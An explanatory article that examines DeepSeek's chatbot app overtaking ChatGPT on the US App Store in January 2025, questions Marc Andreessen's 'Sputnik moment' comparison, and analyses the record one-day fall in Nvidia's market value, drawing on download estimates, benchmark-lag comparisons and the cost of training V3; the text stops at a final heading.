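# DeepSeek overtaking ChatGPT in the US App Store and the "Sputnik moment" claim, January 2025

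## What the App Store ranking showed and what it did not

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company whose chatbot app became the top free iPhone app in the United States on 26 January 2025, ahead of ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. The investor Marc Andreessen had called a DeepSeek model "AI's Sputnik moment", shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17 per cent, and DeepSeek limited new registrations, citing large-scale attacks. Within about a day, reporters and commentators had combined these events into a single story, in which a Chinese newcomer had caught up with the leading American laboratories and American consumers had noticed.

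Apple's ranking is the easiest part of the story to check, but it shows only which free apps people in one country are downloading most at the moment.

Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. The company released DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, in December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The app is a separate product, a chatbot that sends a user's question to DeepSeek's servers and displays the reply. The app was free, including access to R1. At the time, OpenAI charged $200 a month for unlimited use of o1, its reasoning model, and at least $20 a month for limited use, according to Jiang in *Chinese AI disrupter DeepSeek claims top spot in US App Store*.

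### From launch to first place

Sources give six different dates for the app's launch, mostly because the app reached different stores on different days and DeepSeek announced it only afterwards. Jiang dates the US App Store release to 10 January, as does the analytics firm Sensor Tower, cited in Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store*. TestingCatalog's *DeepSeek launches iOS and Android apps, challenging ChatGPT with free AI tools* gives 12 January, and Pandaily's *AI Assistant DeepSeek Official App Launched* (2025) gives the 13th. The Android version followed on 14 January, according to the store listing in Apptopia's *DeepSeek*, and DeepSeek (2025) announced on the 15th that the app was available in both stores.

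*The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (2025), a ranking from Andreessen's venture capital firm a16z, which he co-founded, is the outlier in giving 25 January as the mobile launch date. That must be a mistake, because the analytics firm Appfigures estimated in *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* that American iPhone users had already downloaded the app roughly 99,000 times by Thursday 23 January. For American iPhones, 10 January is the date to use.

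There is a similar muddle over which model people were talking to. Free Malaysia Today named V3 as the model behind the app, while Jiang wrote that DeepSeek had built R1 into it. Both were right. DeepSeek described the app as running on V3, with an optional "Deep-Think mode". When the company released R1 on 20 January it invited people to try the new model through DeepThink, in a post that Hispanic Engineer reprinted. So V3 answered by default, and R1 answered if the user switched the mode on. (The mode was in the app five days before R1 came out, so it must have run on something else at first.)

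R1 nonetheless seems to have set off the rush. Sensor Tower estimated that more than 80 per cent of the app's downloads up to 27 January came in the preceding seven days, after R1's release, although the app had already been available for ten days before that. About two days before the app took first place, it was still number 31 on the US chart.

DeepSeek's rise to the top is usually dated to Sunday 26 January, but Appfigures had it in second place, just below ChatGPT, "as of Sunday". Free Malaysia Today, carrying a report from Beijing on Monday 27 January, wrote that it had overtaken ChatGPT "today". These accounts are all consistent if the app passed ChatGPT later on Sunday, American time, when it was already Monday in Beijing, which is thirteen hours ahead of New York in January. The exact hour remains unclear.

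### What the Top Free chart measures

Apple publishes no formula for its charts. The closest thing to an official description is in the risk assessments it files under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on large online platforms. In *App Store* (2023), Apple wrote that it selects apps for charts such as Top Free Apps by the most downloads over roughly the past 24 hours. Apple (2025) repeated this wording in November 2025, so the description held both before and after DeepSeek's rise. The App Store has 175 separate storefronts, each for one country or region, and an app's rank in one does not show its rank in the others.

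Outside analysts think the ranking depends on more than the number of downloads. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, who looked at the chart that week, argued in *Top of the App Store Pops* that acceleration matters more than volume. An app can climb because many people have suddenly begun to download it, even while more people are downloading an older one. The analytics firm Apptopia claims in *App store rank explained* to have reverse-engineered the ranking, and lists its main ingredients as new users, time spent in the app and the speed of growth, averaged over four to seven days. Its best argument is that Instagram stayed in the US top 20 for two years although nearly every American who wanted it already had it. For downloads alone to have kept it there, Apptopia reasons, the US population would have had to double.

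That argument depends on Apple counting only first-time users. Apple's one-sentence description doesn't specify whether reinstallations and downloads to new phones also count, and those could keep an old app high on the chart for years. Apple also knows its own system, while Apptopia is inferring it from outside. However, one sentence in a regulatory filing doesn't fully specify how the ranking works, and Apple adds that it monitors its charts for manipulation, so some downloads may not count in full. The disagreement matters less for DeepSeek, because on any of these accounts an app that jumps thirty places in two days has had a burst of recent downloads, and first place does not mean it has the most users.

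An app's chart rank is different from its user rating. Reuters, in a report carried by Free Malaysia Today, wrongly called DeepSeek's app the "top-rated free application" in the US App Store, and many outlets repeated the phrase. A rating is the score of one to five stars that users give an app, so "top-rated" suggests that Americans tried DeepSeek and judged it better than ChatGPT. Apple says the number and quality of ratings affect search results, but does not mention them for the charts. Apptopia believes ratings have a small influence on rank, because about 96 per cent of the top 200 iPhone apps in a 2021 sample had four stars or more. But the firm gives no comparable figure for lower-ranked apps, without which the 96 per cent means little, and it observes that lower-rated apps can easily climb Apple's charts when downloads surge. Android Authority's *DeepSeek passes ChatGPT, is now the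 top free app in the US* (2025) used the correct term, "top free app".

A made-up example shows how far apart rank and popularity can be. Suppose an established chatbot has 40 million users in the United States. Most people who want it have it, so it gets 100,000 downloads a day. A newcomer has 200,000 users. Then a week of headlines sends 160,000 people to download it in a single day. By Apple's description the newcomer is now first, with 360,000 users, fewer than one for every hundred of its rival's. A month later the headlines have stopped and only 5,000 people a day download it. It drops far down the chart, although it may well have more users than on the day it led. (If Siegler is right about acceleration, the newcomer could have taken first place on fewer downloads than the established app.)

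The 160,000 figure is about what an app would need to reach first place. 9to5Mac's *The seven things it takes to get an app to the top* reported a Sensor Tower estimate of around 156,000 downloads a day, though that estimate is some years old.

The competition was also thinner than usual in late January 2025. Apple and Google had not yet restored the apps of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to their US stores after the brief TikTok ban. Siegler noted that TikTok and ByteDance's video editor, CapCut, were normally near the top of the chart. Several substitutes had risen in their absence, and another Chinese app, the social network Xiaohongshu, had reached number one the week before. These conditions made reaching number one less exceptional for an unfamiliar Chinese app than it sounded, but they don't explain why DeepSeek passed ChatGPT, which was on the same chart.

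### Downloads, use and revenue

The only published figures for DeepSeek's downloads in those weeks are estimates from analytics firms. Appfigures put the worldwide total at just over a million shortly before the app reached first place, with about 60 per cent from Apple's store. China accounted for 35 per cent of the iPhone downloads and the United States for 15 per cent, or about 99,000. Algeria and Egypt both ranked ahead of the United States on Google Play, the main Android store outside China. The firm's analyst found this order so odd that they checked it twice.

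Downloads then sped up, with the estimated total across both stores rising from one million on Friday 24 January to 2.6 million by the morning of Monday the 27th. Appetizer Mobile's *DeepSeek dethrones ChatGPT* (2025) also gives the 2.6 million figure. By then the app was the top free iPhone app in the United States and 51 other countries. It ranked lower on Google Play in the United States, where one reading that Monday put it 14th and Android Authority saw it in 10th place and climbing.

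Sensor Tower attributed 15 per cent of the DeepSeek app's downloads to the United States, so the total of 2.6 million would include about 390,000 Americans. This is a rough estimate because it combines two firms' figures and counts every download as a person. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users by the middle of February, 175 million of them on the mobile app, according to a16z. When news broke that DeepSeek had overtaken ChatGPT, DeepSeek's total downloads from the two stores were therefore equal to about 1.5 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly mobile users a few weeks later. The 2.6 million excludes people who used DeepSeek's website and downloads from the domestic app stores that most Android users in China rely on, which matters for the app's worldwide reach but hardly affects the American comparison.

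The surge brought DeepSeek a large number of users. Appfigures' *Is AI Here to Stay?* estimated that in February, the app's first full month after the surge, it had 20 million downloads worldwide against 36 million for ChatGPT. That made them the tenth and third most downloaded apps of any kind. a16z, using Sensor Tower data, ranked DeepSeek second among AI apps by monthly mobile users in February, with 15 per cent as many as ChatGPT. DeepSeek's users opened the app slightly more often and stayed slightly longer than users of Perplexity or Anthropic's chatbot Claude, but were well behind ChatGPT's users on both measures. This was a remarkable result for an app six weeks old, and it is much better evidence of DeepSeek's popularity than the chart position is.

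The February figures also show the start of the decline. The app averaged over 700,000 downloads a day that month, or 20 million in 28 days, but the rate had fallen to about 300,000 a day by the time Appfigures wrote up the month.

ChatGPT rose two places from its January position in the worldwide download ranking, and Appfigures suggested that the attention around DeepSeek and Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had helped it. Ariel, an analyst at the firm, estimated in *ChatGPT's Revenue Thrives in the Face of Free Opposition from DeepSeek* (2025) that the ChatGPT app's net revenue, after Apple's and Google's commission, grew by 22 per cent in January to $67 million. Daily revenue reached a record $2.59 million on 17 January and a new high of $2.63 million on 31 January, five days after DeepSeek took first place.

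The 22 per cent is limited evidence, because DeepSeek led the chart only in the last days of the month. Ariel attributed the strong first half of January to ChatGPT's new $200 subscription. He blamed news about DeepSeek for the weaker second half, but a wave of new subscriptions early in the month would produce the same dip. The record on the 31st is stronger evidence. Ariel linked it to renewals, new subscribers and o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI had just introduced. Whatever the causes, people spent more on ChatGPT that day than on any earlier day, while a free rival was widely in the news.

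### The app after January 2025

Windows Central reported in *Is AI all hype?* that DeepSeek had fallen to 51st on the US chart by 27 February 2025. A year after the surge, it was outside the top 500 and ChatGPT was back in first place, according to Siegler's *DeepSought* (2026).

By itself, a fall in rank only means that fewer new people are downloading the app, as in the made-up example. Usage figures are better evidence of a decline, and DeepSeek's fell too. Blacker (2026), in *Gen AI Chatbots*, a monthly brief from Apptopia, estimated that DeepSeek's daily active users in the United States fell from 179,000 in September 2025 to 114,000 in March 2026, when it had about 1 per cent of the daily use of the leading chatbot apps. The American market for such apps grew by 22 per cent over the same months.

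The reasons for the decline are less clear. Ariel pointed to "controversies and server instability" in the first weeks, when many new users were forming their first impression. Several American states barred the app from government devices. OpenAI also released a new reasoning model within days of the surge, so R1 was not a novelty for long. No one has separated these effects, and some decline is normal for any app that millions of people try out of curiosity.

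The evidence above covers only the United States. *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (凤凰网, 2026) summarises a report by the research firm QuestMobile, which counted 130 million monthly users of DeepSeek's app in China in the first half of 2026. The app ranked third among AI apps there, behind ByteDance's Doubao with 382 million and Alibaba's Qianwen with 167 million. Monthly and daily users are not directly comparable, but the difference here is too large to be explained by the choice of measure. DeepSeek's app has a very large user base, but most of its users are outside the United States, where its downloads made it famous.

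### Claude on the same chart

Thirteen months after DeepSeek, Claude also overtook ChatGPT on the US chart, reaching first place for the first time on 28 February 2026. The day before, Anthropic had lost its contract with the Pentagon because it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* connected the ranking to that dispute and described calls on social media to delete ChatGPT. As with DeepSeek, downloads were treated as a measure of public opinion on a political matter, this time the two companies' conduct towards their government rather than American primacy in AI and whether export controls on chips worked.

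Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026, March edition) attributed most of the growth in Claude's downloads to product improvements and advertising. Downloads had been climbing since late January, though growth sped up as the dispute became public. Apptopia also estimated that ChatGPT still had more daily US downloads than Claude on both 28 February and 1 March, when Claude was ranked first. If that is right, and holds for iPhones alone (Apptopia does not specify), the chart cannot be a plain count of the last day's downloads, and Siegler's view that acceleration matters looks more plausible. The estimate could be wrong, but Claude may not have overtaken ChatGPT even in daily downloads.

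Claude's later course was very different from DeepSeek's. Its share of daily users among the leading chatbot apps in the United States was about 1.5 per cent in January 2026 and nearly 4 per cent in February. It rose to 10 per cent in March and 13.1 per cent in April, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) for April and May respectively. Claude's churn, the proportion of users who stop using the app, had also dropped by Apptopia's measure, from 55 per cent in August 2025 to 36 per cent in February, before most of the new users came. The Top Free chart showed a smaller rival in first place and ChatGPT just behind it on both 26 January 2025 and 28 February 2026. It did not show the falling churn, which was the sign that Claude's new users might stay.

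Claude could also gain users without taking them from ChatGPT. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) for June found that 58.3 per cent of Claude's US mobile users also used ChatGPT in January, and that the proportion had grown by May. The firm concluded that Claude was not taking mobile users from ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT's daily use had fallen by 12 per cent since the start of the year.

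## Andreessen's "Sputnik moment" remark and whether the comparison holds

Andreessen posted about R1 twice on X. On Friday 24 January 2025 he called the model "one of the most amazing and impressive breakthroughs I've ever seen" and, since it was open source, "a profound gift to the world". NE Herald's *DeepSeek Chinese AI chatbot pushes American stock market into chaos* reproduces that post. On Sunday 26 January he wrote, "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reproduces the second post with its date but not the hour. Siegler links to the second post, and the number in the link, which X generates from the time of posting, corresponds to 5.16 pm in New York.

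DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT at some point on the same day, so Andreessen may have known about the ranking when he wrote. But both posts name R1, and neither mentions the app, its downloads or Apple's chart.

By Monday morning, reporters had linked Andreessen's remark to the app's ranking. Hetzner placed a heading about the app's first place between his account of the remark and the post itself. Calcalist's *One of the most amazing breakthroughs* followed Andreessen's praise with the claim that "the R1 model" had climbed to the top of Apple's chart. That was wrong, because the chart ranks apps and R1 was only an optional mode in DeepSeek's app. Newcomer's *Market drama sparked by DeepSeek* changed the remark's wording to a "new Sputnik moment" for American researchers.

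### The firm's interest in the comparison

Andreessen was advising Trump at the time, according to Fox Business' *Silicon Valley praising Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*. TechTwisted's *AI's False Sputnik Moment*, an unsigned article that calls the remark self-serving, lists OpenAI, Meta and the defence contractor Anduril among his firm's holdings. If the list is right, those interests conflicted, because fear of China might help Anduril, but a free rival of similar quality was bad for OpenAI's investors.

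The firm's interest in regulation is clearer, because its partners stated it within days. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, Rampell (2025) wrote that the Sputnik analogy was "a bit imprecise" and probably understated the event. He argued that a rocket that explodes takes a year to replace, while software can reach billions of phones at once. He also argued that the space race was mainly about weapons, whereas AI could do almost any kind of work and become the source of most of what people know. He concluded that President Biden's AI policy had held back American companies without stopping Chinese ones, and that the United States needed open models and "low regulatory burdens". He also wrote, wrongly, that Biden's executive order on AI sought to bar open source. The order required developers of the largest models to report to the government and commissioned a study of open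 weights, but it did not ban open source.

On 6 February Andreessen's firm, a16z, released a podcast episode titled *DeepSeek: America's Sputnik Moment for AI?* In its description, a16z asked how founders, researchers and policymakers should act if the answer was yes. According to VoiceRank's timecodes, the Sputnik question took up less than six minutes of the episode, which ran for over forty. Martin Casado, an a16z partner who spoke on the episode, told TechCrunch that DeepSeek showed how "wrongheaded" recent thinking on regulation had been. Kowatek's *How DeepSeek changed Silicon Valley's AI landscape* reposted the article. NYU Stern's *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge* (2025) describes the scepticism of Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, about calls from people like Andreessen for more government support and less regulation.

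None of this makes the comparison false. The policy analyst Dean Ball warned that week that policy agendas were driving much of the exaggerated commentary, "in all different directions". His notes appear in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*. The warning also applies to two of the best-known sceptics, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, because their companies compete with DeepSeek.

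### Sputnik and later "Sputnik moments"

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It weighed 184 pounds and did little except transmit radio beeps. In 1958, President Eisenhower argued that a lasting gap in space technology would threaten American leadership and security, according to *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary by Huw Roberts for the British defence think tank RUSI. That year the United States founded NASA and began funding science teaching through the National Defense Education Act. It landed men on the Moon in 1969.

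American leaders have used the phrase many times since. Barack Obama told Congress in 2011 that "this is our generation's Sputnik moment" when he asked for more spending on research. In 2021 General Mark Milley said China's test of a hypersonic weapon was very close to one.

The investor Kai-Fu Lee had already applied the phrase to China and AI. His book *AI Superpowers* (2018) used it for the victories of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the best human players of the board game Go. AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, and two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The match alone could not have produced a plan that quickly, but the case fits the original Sputnik moment better than DeepSeek does, because a foreign company was plainly ahead and a national programme followed. Commenting on DeepSeek in January 2025, Lee said he felt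 vindicated because his book had predicted that the United States would lead in breakthroughs while China would be better and faster at engineering.

Like Andreessen, the blogger Charles Hugh Smith brought up Sputnik that Sunday, in *Is DeepSeek a Sputnik Moment?* (2025).

### Was it a surprise, and was China ahead?

Many Americans who followed AI had assumed that the United States had a comfortable lead over China. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) put the common estimate of that lead at two to three years. The commentator Fareed Zakaria wrote in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* that the assumption now looked like hubris. He called the episode "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik", because few people in 1957 had believed that the Soviet economy in general was more advanced than America's.

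DeepSeek had improved very quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures how long after the first proprietary model each open-weight model reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. It puts V3, released in December 2024, 9.8 months behind. Using a similar method and a related index, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that R1 was 130 days behind, or a little over four months, when it was released in January 2025. The indices differ, so the size of the improvement is approximate, but a company that halves its distance from the leaders in under a month will surprise people.

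Specialists had less reason to be surprised. Ball had been writing about DeepSeek since May 2024, and had bet that a Chinese lab would reproduce the approach of OpenAI's o1 within three months of its release. He reasoned that a method for training reasoning models is only an algorithm, which no one can keep secret for long. Amodei, in an essay summarised in Every's *DeepSeek's Big Week*, argued that R1's cost savings fitted a known trend and should not have surprised anyone, though he thought the model might still matter for national security. Mowshowitz confirmed Ball's bet but took a middle position. He thought someone was bound to copy o1, but that no one should have expected a copy this good this soon. The Sputnik comparison holds up fairly well on surprise. The Soviet Union had announced its satellite plans two years before the launch, so specialists had some warning then too.

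The comparison holds up much less well on who was ahead. Sputnik was the first satellite, while R1 was a strong answer to o1, which OpenAI had already released. The Diplomat wrote that R1 matched o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and sometimes beat it, at 2 per cent of the price. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's AI research group, also called the two comparable on benchmarks in *Three takeaways from DeepSeek's big week*. But experts told the Wall Street Journal that DeepSeek's technology was still behind OpenAI's and Google's, Fox Business reported. Raschka's 130 days began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. Five days after Andreessen's remark, OpenAI released o3-mini, which the publication Every judged better than R1, though it cost almost twice as much per word.

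Siegler has a good reply to this objection. The United States was also close to space in 1957, and many people believe that only caution and bureaucracy kept it from getting there first. To him Sputnik was a kick that made Americans work faster, and R1 could do the same without being ahead of anything. The dates support him on how close the race was: the first American satellite, Explorer 1, went up on 31 January 1958, only 119 days after Sputnik. That is nearly the same as R1's 130 days, but in 1957 the Americans were the ones behind. (Explorer 1 also weighed about 31 pounds, so the Soviet lead in powerful rockets was larger than the dates suggest.)

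Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "Sputnik moment" means. Roberts defines a real one as a moment when a rival surpasses American capabilities, which R1 did not do. R1 does qualify if the phrase only requires that a rival has come close and that Americans are shocked to find out. It is unclear from Andreessen's six-word remark which meaning he intended.

### Published weights and methods

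Unlike the Soviet Union, which kept its rocket designs and the name of its chief designer secret, DeepSeek published R1's weights under a permissive licence and described how it had trained the model, although it did not release the training data. Because of this openness, Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, preferred to call the release a "Google moment". He was referring to the early 2000s, when Google explained how it ran its search engine on large numbers of cheap computers and other companies could learn from it.

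Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, interpreted R1 in a similar way. He said that DeepSeek had built on open work from Meta and others, and that everyone could now benefit from DeepSeek's work. He concluded that open models were overtaking proprietary ones, not that China was overtaking the United States. Meta published its own open-weight models, so LeCun had an interest in this conclusion.

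The Sputnik comparison is weaker because DeepSeek published its methods. Rivals can adopt published methods within months, and Roberts expected American companies to do so with far more computing power. Mowshowitz thought DeepSeek had made a serious strategic mistake by giving so much away. Ball saw a drawback for the American side too, in that DeepSeek looked so impressive partly because it was one of the few leading teams still publishing detailed research.

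### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The Diplomat argued that R1 had overcome these controls. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules, and had compensated with more efficient software.

Roberts replied that the timing did not support that conclusion. DeepSeek had bought its H800s before the government extended the controls to that chip in October 2023, so R1 did not test the stricter rules. DeepSeek's founder had said that access to chips was the company's biggest challenge. The parent company, High-Flyer, had begun building its chip cluster in 2021, before any restrictions, according to an analysis that Newcomer cites. White House officials were looking into whether DeepSeek had obtained other Nvidia chips through middlemen in Singapore.

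Ball's denial that R1 showed the controls failing carries some weight because he was sceptical of the controls himself. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, called DeepSeek a "wake-up call for America" and wanted the controls tightened. R1 showed that a lab with limited chips could get within about four months of the leaders. Judging whether the controls work also requires knowing how close the same lab would have come with as many chips as it wanted, which R1 could not show.

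### The American response

Trump used Wang's phrase on Monday 27 January, when he told Republican members of Congress that DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries". He was talking about the release and a cheaper way of making AI, though the headline of DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) tied his words to the app's popularity. He also said that American companies would learn to spend less for the same result, which he viewed "as a positive".

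This was much smaller than the founding of NASA. In the remarks DW reports, Trump left the response to industry and announced no programme. The month's largest American project, the $500 billion Stargate plan for AI data centres, can't count as a response because Trump had presented it the week before, one day after R1 came out. AFP's *DeepSeek puts ‘red scare’ into Silicon Valley*, published in the Bangkok Post, reported calls in Silicon Valley to go faster and beat China, but Wang himself said DeepSeek "doesn't change the strategy".

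Mowshowitz worried more about an overreaction than an underreaction. He felt "Missile Gap vibes", a reference to the Soviet missile lead that American politicians warned of after Sputnik, which turned out not to exist. He feared that a government that wrongly believed it was behind might take reckless risks with AI.

A year later Siegler called the episode "more of a hiccup" and a useful wake-up call that had changed attitudes more than plans. Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that it had been "a massive overreaction in the West". But he told CNBC the same month that Chinese labs might be only "a matter of months" behind, according to Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models*. He said they had not yet shown that they could invent something beyond the frontier, on the scale of the transformer, the design that underlies modern language models.

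### The gap in late 2026

By December 2026 Chinese models were still close behind the American leaders but had not passed them. In Raschka's comparison for 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on a combined index, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and an American model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. This lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so the fair comparison with R1 is the lag on the day the weights were released. That was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, about half of R1's 130. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

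Kimi briefly came even closer on another index. When Moonshot introduced the Chinese model in October, it scored 55, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53, and behind only Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be more accurate. If so, indices built on public tests make open models, including Kimi, look closer to the leading models than they are.

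The sources also disagree about whether the gap has narrowed since R1. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's latest release was closer to the frontier than R1 had been, while *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around R1. All of these comparisons leave out Chinese models with unpublished weights, which could be closer to the frontier, and unreleased models from American labs, which could be further ahead.

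The Diplomat's suggestion that China "might be in the lead" has therefore found no support in nearly two years, and Roberts's forecast that it was unlikely to surpass the United States in the medium term has held so far. The claim that China had won and the old estimate of a two- or three-year American lead have both fared badly. Wong had expected DeepSeek's next product to shock people with its quality. Mowshowitz doubted it, because the American companies were investing heavily and would keep improving. He did expect DeepSeek to release a V4 during 2025, but it had still not appeared in late January 2026. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, *How far behind is open-source AI?* measured it at 2.2 months behind the first proprietary model of its level, the smallest gap in the paper's record up to then.

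## The fall in Nvidia's shares and what caused it

Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, from $142.62 at the close on Friday 24 January 2025 to $118.42 at the close on Monday 27 January. Nvidia makes most of the chips that American companies use to train and run AI models. The week before, it had passed Apple to become the most valuable listed company, but by Monday evening it was third. Reuters put the loss in market value at $593 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street up to then (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*).

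A company's market capitalisation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2024), a quarterly filing, lists 24.49 billion shares in mid-November 2024. Each share fell by $24.20, so Nvidia's market capitalisation fell by $592.7 billion, matching the unrounded figure in an earlier version of Carew and colleagues' report.

Many outlets reported a loss of $589 billion rather than $593 billion. The difference comes from a closing price 16 cents higher. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* (2025), a CNBC article, gave the close as $118.58. At that price, each share lost $24.04, or 16.86 per cent, for a total loss of $588.7 billion. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) gave the same percentage. The $118.58 was probably a price from just before the exchange settled the official close, so $593 billion is the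 better figure.

The previous record for a one-day loss in market value was $279 billion, set by Nvidia in September 2024. Before that, it was Meta's $232 billion loss in 2022. Very large companies are more likely to set records in dollars, and Meta had lost a larger share of its value, about 26 per cent. Nvidia's percentage fall on 27 January was its largest since March 2020.

The Nasdaq index, which is heavy in technology companies, fell by 3.1 per cent and the broader S&P 500 by about 1.5 per cent.

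### Why a cheap model worried Nvidia's investors

DeepSeek had said it trained V3 for less than $6 million on Nvidia's weakened H800 chips. If a model about as good as the leading American ones could be trained for so little, American companies might need far fewer chips than they had planned to buy. Nvidia would then sell less and make lower profits than investors had expected. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Carew and colleagues that there might also be less need for large data centres and new power stations to run them.

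The losses fit this reasoning closely. Vertiv, which builds equipment for data centres, fell by 29.9 per cent, and the power company Vistra fell by 28.3 per cent, both much more than Nvidia. Both had risen on hopes of data-centre demand. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, lost only 2.1 per cent. Meta, which buys chips in huge numbers and gives its models away, was up at midday, according to AFP's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025). If investors had mainly feared that DeepSeek would take ChatGPT's users, Microsoft should have fallen more than Vistra.

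A small cut in investors' growth expectations could explain the $593 billion fall in Nvidia's value, even if they did not believe that chip demand would collapse. Nvidia was trading at 56 times its earnings, so most of its value lay in profits it had yet to make. In the simplest valuation formula, a share is worth a year's earnings divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth they expect for ever. A price of 56 times earnings implies a gap of about 1.8 percentage points. The price falls by 17 per cent if the gap widens to 2.15 points, which takes a cut of less than 0.4 points in expected annual growth. The formula is only a rough guide, because no company grows at one rate for ever.

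### What the training cost covered

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, published in December 2024, gives the training cost as $5.576 million. DeepSeek based this on 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, took 2.664 million of those hours. The rest went on extending the amount of text the model could handle at once and on final tuning. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the training would have taken about 57 days, which matches the "two months" in press reports.

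The figure covers the final training run only. DeepSeek wrote in the same report that it left out earlier research and trial experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips, since DeepSeek's calculation treats them as rented. And it is the cost of V3, not R1, the model that Andreessen and others were praising that weekend. (In September 2025 DeepSeek put the additional cost of training R1 from V3 at $294,000.)

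AFP therefore went too far in reporting that DeepSeek had spent "only $5.6 million developing its model", which it compared with the billions that American companies had invested in AI. A final training run is a small part of developing a model, and those billions also paid for data centres that serve hundreds of millions of users. A fairer comparison is with the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei wrote that week had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. By that measure V3 was several times cheaper to train, which is impressive but far short of the hundreds of times implied by AFP's comparison.

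Some people doubted the figure. Wang thought that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's more powerful Hopper chips and could not admit it because of American export controls, and Elon Musk agreed. But a company doesn't have to use all its chips for one training run, so DeepSeek could have had 50,000 and still have trained V3 on 2,048 of them.

### The argument that cheaper AI needs more chips

Several analysts told clients the same day that the effect on demand would be the opposite of what investors feared. Cantor called the fear of a peak in spending on chips "farthest from the truth", expected the industry to want "more compute, not less", and recommended buying Nvidia. The economist William Stanley Jevons made a similar argument in 1865, when he observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal by making steam power worth using in more places. Microsoft's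 chief executive, Satya Nadella, applied this "Jevons paradox" to AI as the sell-off was beginning.

If cheaper AI needs a tenth of the computing power for each task, its use has to grow more than tenfold before total demand for Nvidia's chips rises. Whether that happens depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices, which nobody could have known in January 2025.

Bernstein's analysts thought the market's reaction was overblown. Even if DeepSeek had cut the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of ten, they wrote, the cost of training leading models was already growing by about that much every year, so the saving would offset one year's growth. They expected AI companies to use up any computing capacity that became free.

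In a statement quoted in *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, Nvidia praised R1 as an example of "test-time scaling", in which a model gives better answers by doing more computing after the user has asked a question. Nvidia said that running models this way "requires significant numbers of NVIDIA GPUs", meaning its chips. The technical point is sound, though Nvidia obviously wanted investors to believe it. R1 works through intermediate steps, so each answer takes more computing than a direct reply from V3 would, and a low training cost therefore does not imply a low running cost.

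Daniel Morgan, a portfolio manager at Synovus Trust, which owned almost a million Nvidia shares, called the fall an overreaction. He said DeepSeek's model was for phones and PCs rather than data centres, but the model behind the app runs in data centres.

The big buyers of chips did not cut back. In the first week of February, Alphabet announced plans to invest about $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, much of it in AI infrastructure. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was about $35 billion in the autumn of 2024 and first passed $100 billion in the autumn of 2026. The prediction that DeepSeek's methods would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips was wrong, at least over those two years. The growth in demand doesn't prove the Jevons argument, because much of the spending came from companies competing to build larger models, and they might have bought as many chips if DeepSeek had never existed.

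### Did the ranking cause the fall?

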